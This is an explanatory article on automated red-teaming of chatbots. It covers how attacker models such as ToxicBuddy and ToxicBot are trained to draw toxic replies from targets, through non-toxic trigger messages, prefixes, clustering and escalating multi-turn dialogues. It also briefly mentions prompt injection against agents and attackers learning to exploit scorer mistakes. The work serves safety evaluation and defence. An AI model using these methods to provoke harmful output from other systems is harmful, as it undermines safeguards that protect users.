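# Red-teaming chatbots with a fine-tuned attacker model: how the attackers are built and how their results should be judged

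## The attacker, the target and the scorer

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone malicious does. To red-team a chatbot, a tester writes to it, tries to get it to produce an insult or dangerous advice, and notes what worked. People did this by hand at first, and still do, but since about 2022 researchers have also used a second language model as the tester. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next.

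The method has three parts. An *attacker model* sends messages to the *target*, which is the chatbot under test. A *scorer* then decides whether a reply counts as toxic or harmful. The scorer can be a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), a fixed rule, another language model, or a person.

### Tay and the paid provocateurs

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016 and was apologising for it by Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft aimed the bot at 18-to-24-year-olds on social media, that a subset of users mounted a coordinated attack on it, and that the company had switched it off within 24 hours. By then Tay had sent racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers, according to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and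 colleagues, 2022). The paper opens with a line from Microsoft's apology, which said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft needed a person or a program to think of attacks it had missed, because more care over the ones it already knew about would not have helped.

One answer was to hire people to do what Tay's attackers had done. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook AI Research, describes such a project. The researchers recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker started a conversation with a chatbot that ran to 14 messages, counting both sides. The instructions were to talk naturally while goading the bot into saying something unsafe.

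The worker chatting with the bot guessed after every reply how much of the population would consider it unsafe: nearly nobody, under 10%, under half, or half or more. At least three other workers then labelled the text separately. A bot's reply went into the dataset as unsafe if the worker in the conversation chose "half or more", or if at least half of everyone who rated it called it unsafe. Xu and colleagues gave that worker's "half or more" rating extra weight because someone in a conversation usually pays closer attention than someone reading it afterwards.

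The resulting dataset, BAD, holds 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labeled offensive, and bots wrote a third of those, so there are roughly 10,000 offensive bot replies to learn from. The labels are noisy; when raters judged only whether a message was safe or offensive, their agreement was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States.

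BAD also gives some idea of how to provoke a bot effectively. When Xu and colleagues told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity, the bots' unsafe replies became more frequent, while the workers' own unsafe messages became rarer. This comparison accounts for which bot each worker had. Overall, bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and only 12.9% of safe ones, but these figures combine bots of very different robustness. Workers also improved with practice, both from one conversation to the next and within a single conversation, perhaps because they were working out the particular bot's weak spots.

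The data was immediately useful for defence. On a fixed test of 180 provocative dialogues, Facebook's BlenderBot gave safe replies 55% of the time on its own and 94.4% of the time with a filter trained partly on BAD. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) still lists the dataset among the training and test material for entrants in a research competition.

BAD was expensive to expand because every new conversation needed another paid worker. Perez and colleagues say they automated the writing of test messages because the expense of human writers limits both the number of messages and their variety. Their simplest attacker model produced half a million distinct questions. They still present the method as a complement to human testers, and do not expect it to find every critical oversight.

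### The loop

Perez and colleagues also supply a compact notation. Write $x_i$ for the attacker model's $i$-th message and $y_i$ for the target's $i$-th reply, so that a test conversation is the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ A language model does not hold one fixed next sentence. It assigns a probability to every possible one, and the software then picks from among them. For the attacker model (the subscript r is for "red") this reads

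$$x_i \sim p_r(x_i \mid y_{i-1}, x_{i-1}, \ldots, y_1, x_1)$$

The vertical bar means "given", and everything to its right is the conversation so far. The target works the same way, except that it also has the newest message to answer:

$$y_i \sim p_t(y_i \mid x_i, y_{i-1}, x_{i-1}, \ldots, y_1, x_1)$$

The attacker model writes $x_1$ from its instructions alone, or the experimenter takes $x_1$ from a prepared list, in which case it is called an *opener*. The target replies with $y_1$. The attacker model reads both messages and writes $x_2$, the target replies with $y_2$, and so on up to a limit, which Perez and colleagues set at 16 messages, eight from each side. The scorer, $r(x, y)$, rates each reply $y$ given the message $x$ that prompted it. In Perez and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the scorer also took the earlier conversation into account.

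If the loop stops after $y_1$, the history drops out of the formulas, leaving $p_r(x)$, $p_t(y \mid x)$ and $r(x, y)$. Much of the early work uses only this single-message test, which can find a good deal. In one exchange from Perez and colleagues, the attacker model asks an inoffensive question about what advice the target would give it if it could travel back to the past, and the target calls it an idiot for asking an AI. But a single message can't follow up on the target's reply. An attacker model that has read $y_1$ can press on a half-admission or drop a line of questioning that isn't working, as BAD's workers learned to do.

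More recent systems keep the loop and add a goal. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a fourth role, a goal generator that gives the attacker model something specific to achieve. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), each goal is a piece of unsafe content, and the conversation runs until the target produces it or the turns run out. With a goal set, the scorer judges whether a reply fulfils that goal rather than whether it is toxic in general, so even a polite reply can count as a success for the attacker.

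### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. It can then write fluently but has no particular tendency to provoke anyone. A prompt (a few lines of instruction placed before its output) may be enough to turn it into an attacker model, and Perez and colleagues began that way. Researchers train the model further to make it a more effective attacker.

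*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the prediction exercise on a small set of chosen examples. For each example, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the model gives that text a higher probability than before. If $D$ is the set of examples, the aim is to make

$$\sum_{x \in D} \log p_r(x)$$

as large as possible. Perez and colleagues filled $D$ with the questions from their prompted attacker that had already drawn offensive replies, and went through the set only once, so that the model would not simply memorise it. The examples can also be whole conversations. Some of these are *crafted dialogues*, which researchers assemble on purpose, for instance from comments sorted by toxicity, instead of recording people talking. Either way the target takes no part in this stage. The model learns what a successful message looks like, and nobody checks during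 training whether its own messages succeed.

*Reinforcement learning* puts that check into the training. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and the scorer's verdict becomes a reward. The training program then makes high-reward messages more likely and low-reward ones less so, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The quantity to maximise is now an average over messages the attacker model itself writes and the replies they draw:

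$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r,\; y \sim p_t}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

This formula contains no examples of good attacks, so the model can find messages that no person wrote and no dataset contains. It can also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, because a harmless reply that is wrongly flagged earns the same reward as a bad one.

The two kinds of training are often combined. Perez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from their supervised model, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* follows the same order. It does so because modern language models come with safety training, which the supervised stage has to weaken before the model will act as the attacker, and because that stage teaches the model the required output format.

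### What kind of target, and how much of it the attacker can see

The targets in the early studies were *open-domain chatbots*, which will talk about anything. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) contrast them with task-oriented systems that book restaurants or help with online shopping. They say open-domain chatbots are more prone to toxicity because nobody can inspect every topic in advance and because the training data usually comes from social media, with the offensive parts included. Tay was an open-domain chatbot, as was Luda, a South Korean bot suspended in 2021 after complaints of hateful speech.

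Current targets are more often general assistants, or agents that browse the web and run programs for a user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker model for these targets. The model specialises in prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or file so that an agent reading it follows the planted instructions instead of the user's.

Most of this work assumes only *query access*. The attacker can send the target messages and read its replies, but cannot see the target's weights or calculate how a small change of wording would shift its output. Perez and colleagues chose this assumption so that their method would work with a wide range of targets and scorers. Ordinary users have the same access.

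In practice the term covers a wide range of access to the target. Wallace and colleagues limit the number of queries their attacker can make, but it often also sees log-likelihoods, which record how probable the target considered each piece of its text. Few real attackers would have that information. Si and colleagues give their attacker much less access. They build the attacker model using chatbots on their own machines, then try it on different chatbots with little interaction beforehand. A test is *closed-world* if its target helped to build the attacker model, and *open-world* otherwise.

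### From a toxicity score to a label

Si and colleagues used the Perspective API as their scorer. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run this free service since 2017. A researcher's program sends it a short text and receives a number from 0 to 1. On its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service can also score narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

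The score comes from a system that Jigsaw trained on comments rated by people. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that each comment's label was the share of raters who called it toxic, so six raters out of ten gave 0.6. A score of 0.6 for a new text is a prediction that about six readers in ten would call it toxic. It does not measure how bad the text is, and Hartmann and colleagues doubt that it reliably tracks agreement among readers either.

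To count toxic replies, researchers turn each score into a yes or no by choosing a threshold. Si and colleagues label a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an influential test of toxic text generation, uses the same threshold. Although 0.5 is a natural choice, *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, uses 0.75 and cites the API's own documentation for it. A reply that scores 0.6 is toxic under the first rule but not toxic under the second. Both rules also ignore how far a score is from the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5, a reply that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.97.

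Si and colleagues apply the threshold to both the message and the reply, which sorts each pair into one of four groups. They care most about the non-toxic to toxic (NT2T) group, where an acceptable message draws an unacceptable reply. A filter that only checks users' messages for toxic language would let such a message through.

Researchers will soon have to score replies some other way, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Many newer studies have already switched to language models as judges. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), for example, the judge uses a written rubric for each goal.

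### The design choices side by side

The table compares four attackers, two from 2022 and two from 2026. The last row matters most, because "success" means something different in each column. For Si and colleagues, it is a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. For Wallace and colleagues, it is a test case in which at least one attack worked, however many failed. Percentages from different columns therefore cannot sensibly be compared.

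| Choice | Perez and colleagues, reward-trained attacker | Si and colleagues | *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its own earlier questions that drew offensive replies | Non-toxic forum comments that drew toxic replies | Attack goals, each with a rubric | Scenarios adapted from existing capability tasks |
| Training signal | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning against defenders that train at the same time |
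| Number of turns | One message, one reply | One message, one reply | One reply scored per attack | Repeated trial attacks, then a final one; several turns in some settings |
| Target | A chatbot version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher | BlenderBot in three sizes, TwitterBot, DialoGPT | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it, Mixtral-8x22B | A varied group of OpenAI models, many acting as agents |
| Scorer | Classifier trained on BAD | Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | Language model as judge, with the rubric | Checks specific to each scenario, plus a test that the attack is valid |
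| Success measure | Share of replies the classifier calls offensive | Share of non-toxic messages that draw a toxic reply | Attack success rate | Share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds |

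## Fine-tuning an attacker to write single messages

The simplest kind of trained attacker model writes a single message. Si and colleagues built one in 2022 and called it ToxicBuddy. They collected inoffensive forum comments that had drawn toxic replies from a chatbot, then fine-tuned a small language model to write similar comments. Their targets were much smaller than current assistants, so the percentages describe the chatbots of that time. The study is still useful because its tables are detailed enough to check whether the training helped, and they show that it made the attack less effective against one of the two chatbots that supplied the training data.

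### Two million comments

Si and colleagues began by measuring how chatbots respond to ordinary forum comments. They randomly sampled a million comments from /pol/, 4chan's notoriously toxic politics board, and another million from four Reddit communities (funny, movies, politics and worldnews). They sent each comment as a single message to two chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. BlenderBot-small has about 90 million parameters and was fine-tuned on friendly conversations. TwitterBot has more than 700 million parameters and was trained on tweets.

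The study used the Perspective API's 0.5 threshold to sort the pairs into four classes: toxic to toxic, toxic to non-toxic, non-toxic to toxic (NT2T) and non-toxic to non-toxic. Its NT2T rate is the share of *all* pairs in the NT2T class, including pairs that began with a toxic message in the total.

On the 4chan comments, the NT2T rate was 5.21% for BlenderBot-small and 2.68% for TwitterBot. On Reddit comments it ranged from 0.45% to 1.46%. BlenderBot-small's 4chan rate is higher than its toxic-to-toxic share of 3.17% because about 72% of the 4chan comments were non-toxic. Toxic comments were still more likely to draw a toxic reply. BlenderBot-small gave one to 11.3% of the toxic comments and 7.3% of the non-toxic ones. For TwitterBot the gap was wider, at 15.3% against 3.7%.

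Si and colleagues then looked at which non-toxic comments had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot-small. Many mentioned race, gender or politicians, and many were questions, including vague ones with no sensitive subject. They concluded that questions are more likely than statements to trigger a toxic reply. But they counted questions only among the comments that had triggered one. If questions were just as common among the comments that drew harmless replies, they were no more likely than statements to trigger toxic ones.

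### From comments to an attacker model

Si and colleagues used the successful non-toxic 4chan comments as training data, with a separate set for each chatbot. At the rates above, the sets had roughly 52,000 comments for BlenderBot-small and 27,000 for TwitterBot. The researchers used each set to fine-tune a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019.

ToxicBuddy was trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, so the target's replies were used only beforehand, to select the training comments. Nothing in the training penalised toxic wording. ToxicBuddy's messages are mostly non-toxic because its training examples were, though 4.6% of the messages from the BlenderBot-small version and 7.7% from the TwitterBot version scored as toxic.

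The software picks each word of an attack at random from the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to 90%. This keeps the messages varied while excluding very unlikely words. Si and colleagues generated 3,000 messages with each version of the attacker model.

### Did the training help?

In the closed-world test, each version attacked the chatbot that had supplied its training data. The NT2T rate was 2.70% on BlenderBot-small and 23.47% on TwitterBot. The table compares these results with those for the raw 4chan comments. Its last column, calculated from the others, excludes pairs that began with a toxic message.

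| Messages | Target | Toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic | NT2T | Non-toxic to non-toxic | Toxic replies per 100 non-toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 4chan comments | BlenderBot-small | 3.17% | 24.98% | 5.21% | 66.64% | 7.3 |
| ToxicBuddy | BlenderBot-small | 0.63% | 3.97% | 2.70% | 92.70% | 2.8 |
| Raw 4chan comments | TwitterBot | 4.30% | 23.87% | 2.68% | 69.15% | 3.7 |
| ToxicBuddy | TwitterBot | 2.93% | 4.77% | 23.47% | 68.83% | 25.4 |

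The NT2T rate rose almost ninefold on TwitterBot but fell by about half on BlenderBot-small, where random comments from /pol/ succeeded more often than messages from a model trained on the comments that had worked.

The two BlenderBot-small figures are comparable because both are shares of all pairs, from the same target with the same scorer and threshold. The mix of messages differs, since 28% of the raw comments were toxic and so could not count towards NT2T. But correcting for that makes the attacker model look worse, with 2.8 successes per hundred non-toxic messages against 7.3 for the raw comments. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because a rate of 2.70% measured on 3,000 messages (81 successes) would typically be off by no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

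Si and colleagues suggest that BlenderBot-small is so sensitive to its input that any small change of wording makes the attack fail. Some of the replies they print are barely coherent, which fits this explanation, and they suspect that a rare word in a vague question can make the chatbot produce near-random text. If a comment worked because of one odd word, a model that learns the general style of such comments will mostly miss what made it work.

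A much tougher comparison for the closed-world test is to resend the training comments to the same chatbot. This would succeed almost every time, far above even 23.47%, because both chatbots chose their replies by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial replies at each step and outputs the best complete one. Beam search involves no random draw, so the same message should get the same reply every time. ToxicBuddy can therefore only be useful for writing *new* messages, which might get past a list of known attacks or work on a chatbot that nobody has searched.

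### Prefixes and clusters

Si and colleagues tried two ways to improve the TwitterBot version. The first was to start each message with a common phrase from the successful comments. Using the 30 most common three-word phrases raised the closed-world rate from 23.47% to 32.60%, but using two-word phrases lowered it to 19.57%.

The second was to select the training data more carefully. The researchers grouped the successful comments into 100 clusters by meaning, ranked the clusters by the average toxicity of the replies, and trained only on the top 25. The rate rose to 37.67%. Choosing the 25 clusters with the mildest messages instead gave 31.70%. Ranking by replies probably works better because it uses the target's behaviour, whereas a mild message may have drawn a reply that only just passed the toxicity threshold.

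Both additions made the messages more alike. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in one text overlap with those in the rest of the collection, so a higher score means more repetition. For three-word sequences, the score rose from 0.237 to 0.322 with clustering by replies and to 0.472 with three-word prefixes. Si and colleagues observe that an attacker would want the higher success rate, while someone studying a chatbot's faults may learn more from a varied set of failures.

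### Chatbots outside the training data

For the open-world test, Si and colleagues took the attacker model built with TwitterBot and sent its messages to three other chatbots: BlenderBot-medium (360 million parameters), BlenderBot-large (2.7 billion parameters) and DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit discussions. They also sent the chatbots three sets of human-written messages: polite chat, messages that crowdworkers had written to be offensive, and messages from BAD, written by people trying to provoke a bot. The table gives the NT2T rates.

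| Messages | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy with clustering | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
| ToxicBuddy with prefixes | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Polite chat | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Offensive messages | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| BAD messages | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |

The attack also worked on the other chatbots, though much less often than on TwitterBot, and it beat the human-written messages on every chatbot. Some of that lead arises because NT2T counts only toxic replies to non-toxic messages. The offensive messages had an average toxicity score of 0.671, so most of the toxic replies they drew could not count. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), on which these comparison sets were based, reports the share of all replies that were toxic, whether or not the message was. Offensive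 messages from the same crowdsourced collection drew toxic replies from BlenderBot-large 17.2% of the time and from DialoGPT 17.8%. That test used only 180 messages and different chatbot settings, so the exact figures don't transfer, but the difference from the NT2T results is too large to ignore. ToxicBuddy was better at getting toxic replies with non-toxic messages, but was not shown to be better at getting toxic replies overall.

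The BAD messages were also at a disadvantage, because people had written them as turns in a conversation with a particular bot, and here each one was sent without the rest of that conversation.

Si and colleagues report no open-world results for raw 4chan comments, or for the comments that had already worked on TwitterBot, so their open-world results can't show whether training ToxicBuddy helped. After the result on BlenderBot-small, nobody can assume that ToxicBuddy would have beaten either set of comments.

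How much clustering and prefixes help also depends partly on the scorer. On both BlenderBots, a second classifier likewise flagged more unsafe replies with these additions. On DialoGPT, prefixes raised the Perspective-based rate from 8.27% to 10.70%, but the share that the second classifier flagged fell from 3.70% to 3.27%.

### Starting from the reply

ToxicBuddy's training data uses only one reply per comment, and nothing filters its new messages by whether they work. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) addressed both points in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*. They took 38,472 human messages from BAD and collected ten replies to each message from each of three chatbots, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2. They kept the 14,302 messages for which at least half of each chatbot's replies were unsafe.

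Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned DialoGPT to take an unsafe reply $y$ and write a message $x$ that could have come before it. This training raises $\log p_r(x \mid y)$, whereas ToxicBuddy's raises $\log p_r(x)$. Of 42,906 new messages, 22,069 (51%) passed the same three-chatbot test. This rate is far higher than ToxicBuddy's, but the comparison is uneven because Zhang and colleagues allowed toxic messages, and the average toxicity score in their finished dataset was 0.57. All three chatbots had also helped to select the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the messages would work on other chatbots.

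Working backwards has a catch. A message can be probable before a given reply just because it is a common thing to write, and common messages need not *cause* that reply. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

For a fixed reply $y$, $p(y)$ is constant, so the messages $x$ most likely to produce it are those with the highest ratio of $p(x \mid y)$ to their everyday probability $p(x)$. Zhang and colleagues built this ratio into a variant of their generator and added a term that discourages toxic wording.

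### Three defences and their cost

Si and colleagues tested three defences against the TwitterBot version of ToxicBuddy. One was *knowledge distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. BlenderBot-medium, a distilled copy of BlenderBot-large, had an NT2T rate of 3.27%, compared with 6.67% for the large model. With clustering, the rates were 4.03% and 10.57%. Ordinary conversation seemed barely affected. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 27.3 for the small chatbot and 28.0 for the large one. But the small chatbot also has less than a seventh of the parameters, and without an undistilled BlenderBot of the same size, the test can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

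A *safety filter*, which replaces replies that a classifier judges unsafe, worked best. It cut the rates for the basic attack to 0.37% on BlenderBot-medium, 0.80% on BlenderBot-large and 2.93% on DialoGPT. With prefixes, the rate on DialoGPT was still 3.83%. Si and colleagues call the loss of usefulness significant, because users who sent something harmless get no proper answer, but they do not measure it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) replaces unsafe replies with a stock apology or an abrupt change of subject, which becomes tiresome if the filter is triggered too often. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* gives a rough idea of how often that might happen. In polite conversation, a similar classifier flagged 2.2% of BlenderBot-large's replies and 8.3% of DialoGPT's. One of the flagged replies only expressed a preference for whiskey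 over wine.

The third defence was a version of BlenderBot-large fine-tuned on the 7,881 dialogues collected in *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021). In each dialogue, one speaker says something unacceptable, the other objects, and the first takes the criticism well. Ung and colleagues wanted chatbots to apologise instead of doubling down, and said explicitly that they were not trying to make them safer. Even so, the fine-tuned chatbot had an NT2T rate of 2.77%, down from 6.67%, though prefixes brought it back up to 5.73%. Ung and colleagues found that the fine-tuning had little effect on ordinary chat, with perplexity on human conversation rising from 11.6 to 11.8. They had mixed ordinary conversations into the training, since the new dialogues alone would have produced a chatbot that apologises for everything.

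None of the defences was tested against an attacker model trained against it. ToxicBuddy's messages came from a search of TwitterBot with no defence in place, and repeating that search on a filtered chatbot might find comments that the filter misses.

### What one message cannot test

Si and colleagues left longer conversations to future work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, took ToxicBuddy messages that had failed on their own and sent them five at a time within one conversation. In the example they print, DialoGPT's reply to the last message scores 0.341 when that message is sent alone and 0.666 when it follows the other four. DialoGPT chose its words partly at random in this test, so the difference in a single example might be due to chance.

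Chen and colleagues gathered 205 openers that had led to a toxic reply somewhere in a conversation between DialoGPT and their own conversational attacker model. Only 37 of them drew a toxic reply when sent alone. Part of the difference is that a five-turn conversation gives the target five chances to give a toxic reply, and the attacker model writes the later messages. But a one-message test would have classed the other 168 openers as harmless. Perez and colleagues had already found that offensive replies early in a conversation tend to lead to more of them later, which a test that stops after the first reply cannot detect.

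## Building a conversational attacker from crafted dialogues

ToxicBuddy sends one message and does not use the reply. Chen and colleagues built ToxicBot, an attacker model that can hold a conversation. (One version of their paper calls it ToxicChat, which is also the name of an unrelated dataset for toxicity detection.) ToxicBot is a small chatbot fine-tuned on 1,000 artificial dialogues, each made of ten unrelated internet comments. The main idea was to order the comments so that the dialogue gets nastier as it goes on.

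Sorting raised the share of conversations with a toxic reply from 10% to 42%. But the sorted dialogues also contained a larger share of toxic comments, and in another test an attacker trained on unsorted dialogues reached 36%.

### The pilot

Chen and colleagues developed ToxicBot from the test described earlier, in which they sent failed ToxicBuddy messages five at a time in one conversation. They drew 50 random sequences from three sets of ten messages and tried each sequence on BlenderBot-medium, BlenderBot-large and DialoGPT-medium. Some of these conversations turned toxic.

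In the DialoGPT example that Chen and colleagues print, the replies get steadily worse during the conversation, but the second reply is milder than the one DialoGPT gives when the same message is sent alone (0.175 against 0.450). BlenderBot gives clearer evidence because its beam search is deterministic. If a message fails alone but works in a conversation with the same BlenderBot, the earlier turns must have made the difference.

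Chen and colleagues compared the pilot conversations that had turned toxic with those that hadn't, and concluded that messages in rising order of toxicity are more likely to succeed than messages in random order. The pilot didn't test this, because every sequence was random.

The two groups differed most clearly in the gap between each message's toxicity score and its reply's, which averaged 0.5 for the BlenderBot conversations that turned toxic. Every reply before the toxic one scores below 0.5, so an average that high would be hard to reach without including the toxic reply itself. If it was included, the measure partly shows that toxic conversations contain toxic replies. A second measure tracked whether toxicity rose from one turn to the next, which is what matters for escalation, but it hardly differed between the two groups.

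### A thousand stitched dialogues

The comments came from a dataset that Jigsaw released in 2019. It holds about 1.8 million comments from the commenting platform Civil Comments, with toxicity scores based on human ratings. Chen and colleagues used only comments shorter than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), because chatbots of the time struggled with long conversations. They made 1,000 dialogues of ten comments each, using five as messages and five as replies.

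They then fine-tuned DialoGPT-medium on the dialogues for three epochs, meaning three passes through the data. DialoGPT-medium has about 345 million parameters and had already learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges, so it could hold a simple conversation before the fine-tuning began. If $c_1, \ldots, c_{10}$ are the comments in one dialogue, the training raises

$$\sum_{n=2}^{10} \log p(c_n \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{n-1})$$

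ToxicBot learns to predict every comment after the first from the ones before it. Odd-numbered comments are the attacker's and even-numbered ones are the target's, so it is trained on both sides of the conversation, although in a test it writes only the attacker's.

Each test conversation has five turns. The experimenter supplies the opener, the target replies, and ToxicBot generates the other four messages, each based on the conversation so far. ToxicBot gets no score or other signal about how well the attack is going. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding feedback during the conversation.

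### Four ways to arrange the comments

Chen and colleagues trained a version of ToxicBot on each of four kinds of dialogue:

- **Random sample (RS):** comments of any toxicity, in any order.
- **Non-toxic only (NT):** comments that score below 0.5, in rising order of toxicity.
- **Sorted ascending (SA):** one comment from each of ten toxicity bands (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), from the mildest to the most toxic.
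- **Split sorted ascending (SSA):** comments from the same ten bands, with the five non-toxic ones as messages and the five toxic ones as replies. Both sets rise in toxicity.

The last two are easiest to compare with numbers. The table takes ten invented scores, one from each band, and arranges them both ways.

| Turn | SA: message | SA: reply | SSA: message | SSA: reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
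| 2 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Under SA, both speakers become toxic about halfway through. Under SSA, the attacker's toxicity stays below 0.5 throughout, while the other speaker is toxic from the first reply. Chen and colleagues designed SSA to teach the attacker to provoke toxic replies with non-toxic messages.

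However, the SSA data contains no examples of a message provoking a reply. Each "reply" is a comment that another person wrote about something else, so it would be just as toxic after any other message. ToxicBuddy's training comments had at least drawn toxic replies from a real chatbot.

### What sorting changed

Chen and colleagues report two success rates. The *toxic conversation rate* (TSG, for "toxic sentence generation") is the share of conversations in which the target gives at least one toxic reply. The *non-toxic-to-toxic rate* (NT2T) is the share in which a toxic reply follows a non-toxic message. The rest of the conversation can include toxic messages, so the attacker can be toxic in one turn and still score an NT2T success in a later one.

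Si and colleagues also used the term "NT2T rate", but for the share of message-reply pairs that succeed, which gives much lower numbers. For example, 100 five-turn conversations contain 500 pairs. If 13 pairs succeed, each in a different conversation, the NT2T rate is 13% by Chen and colleagues' count and 2.6% by Si and colleagues'.

The table shows the results against DialoGPT-medium, with 100 conversations per row. This is the closed-world test because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model into ToxicBot. The fourth column is TSG minus NT2T, the conversations where toxic replies followed only toxic messages. The last column is the average toxicity score of all messages sent to the target, including the opener.

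| Training dialogues | TSG | NT2T | Toxic replies only to toxic messages | Attacker's own toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample (RS) | 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.087 |
| Non-toxic only (NT) | 12% | 8% | 4% | 0.356 |
| Sorted ascending (SA) | 42% | 13% | 29% | 0.355 |
| Split sorted ascending (SSA) | 37% | 13% | 24% | 0.186 |

With 100 conversations, the rise in TSG from 10% to 42% is far too large to be due to chance. The five-point gap between SA and SSA and the rise in NT2T from 7% to 13% could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra successes are in the fourth column, which grew from 3% to 29%, so sorting mainly produced an attacker that is toxic itself and gets toxic replies.

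Chen and colleagues present ToxicBot mainly as a way to find toxic replies to *non-toxic* messages, but the evidence that sorting helps find such replies is weak. A developer would also want to know if a chatbot answers insults with insults, since that is a fault too.

They also checked whether 100 conversations were enough by running 500 with each version, using openers from RealToxicityPrompts. The success rates barely changed, so the results are less likely to be due to a lucky batch of conversations. The check doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained each version on newly drawn comments.

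### Escalation or a more toxic style?

There isn't much to learn about conversation from a stack of unrelated comments. In the random dialogues, the researchers drew each comment independently of the others, so the earlier comments contain no information about the next one:

$$p(c_n \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{n-1}) = p(c_n)$$

No comment in the SA dialogues answers another, so the history helps predict only how toxic the next comment should be. A model does best by ignoring the rest of the conversation and imitating comments in general. It can learn to write something a little more toxic each turn, but not how to answer a particular reply. Any ability ToxicBot has to stay on topic comes from DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit.

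Older research also casts doubt on whether models learn much from the order of a dialogue. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, shuffled the turns within each training conversation. This had little effect on how well the models predicted text or on tests of what they had learned about conversation. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019) altered the history before a model's reply and found that most changes made little difference, even shuffling the words within every turn. However, Saleh and colleagues' models had at most about 70 million parameters, and toxicity scores in sorted order are a much simpler pattern than a real conversation, so DialoGPT-medium might still learn it.

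The comparison between SA and SSA suggests that the position of comments in the training dialogues affected what ToxicBot wrote. Both use one comment from each toxicity band and differ only in where the comments go. If ToxicBot had learned only a toxic style, the two versions should be about equally toxic, but the SA attacker's messages averaged 0.355 and the SSA attacker's 0.186. The training data would predict a difference in this direction, since the messages in the invented example above average 0.44 under SA and 0.24 under SSA.

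This still doesn't show that escalation makes the target toxic. Unlike the RS dialogues, the SA dialogues rise in toxicity, but half their comments are also toxic. Random samples probably contain far fewer toxic comments, since even on 4chan's /pol/ about 72% of comments were non-toxic. Rising toxicity alone had very little effect, since the NT dialogues also rise in toxicity but contain no toxic comments, and they gave a TSG of only 12%.

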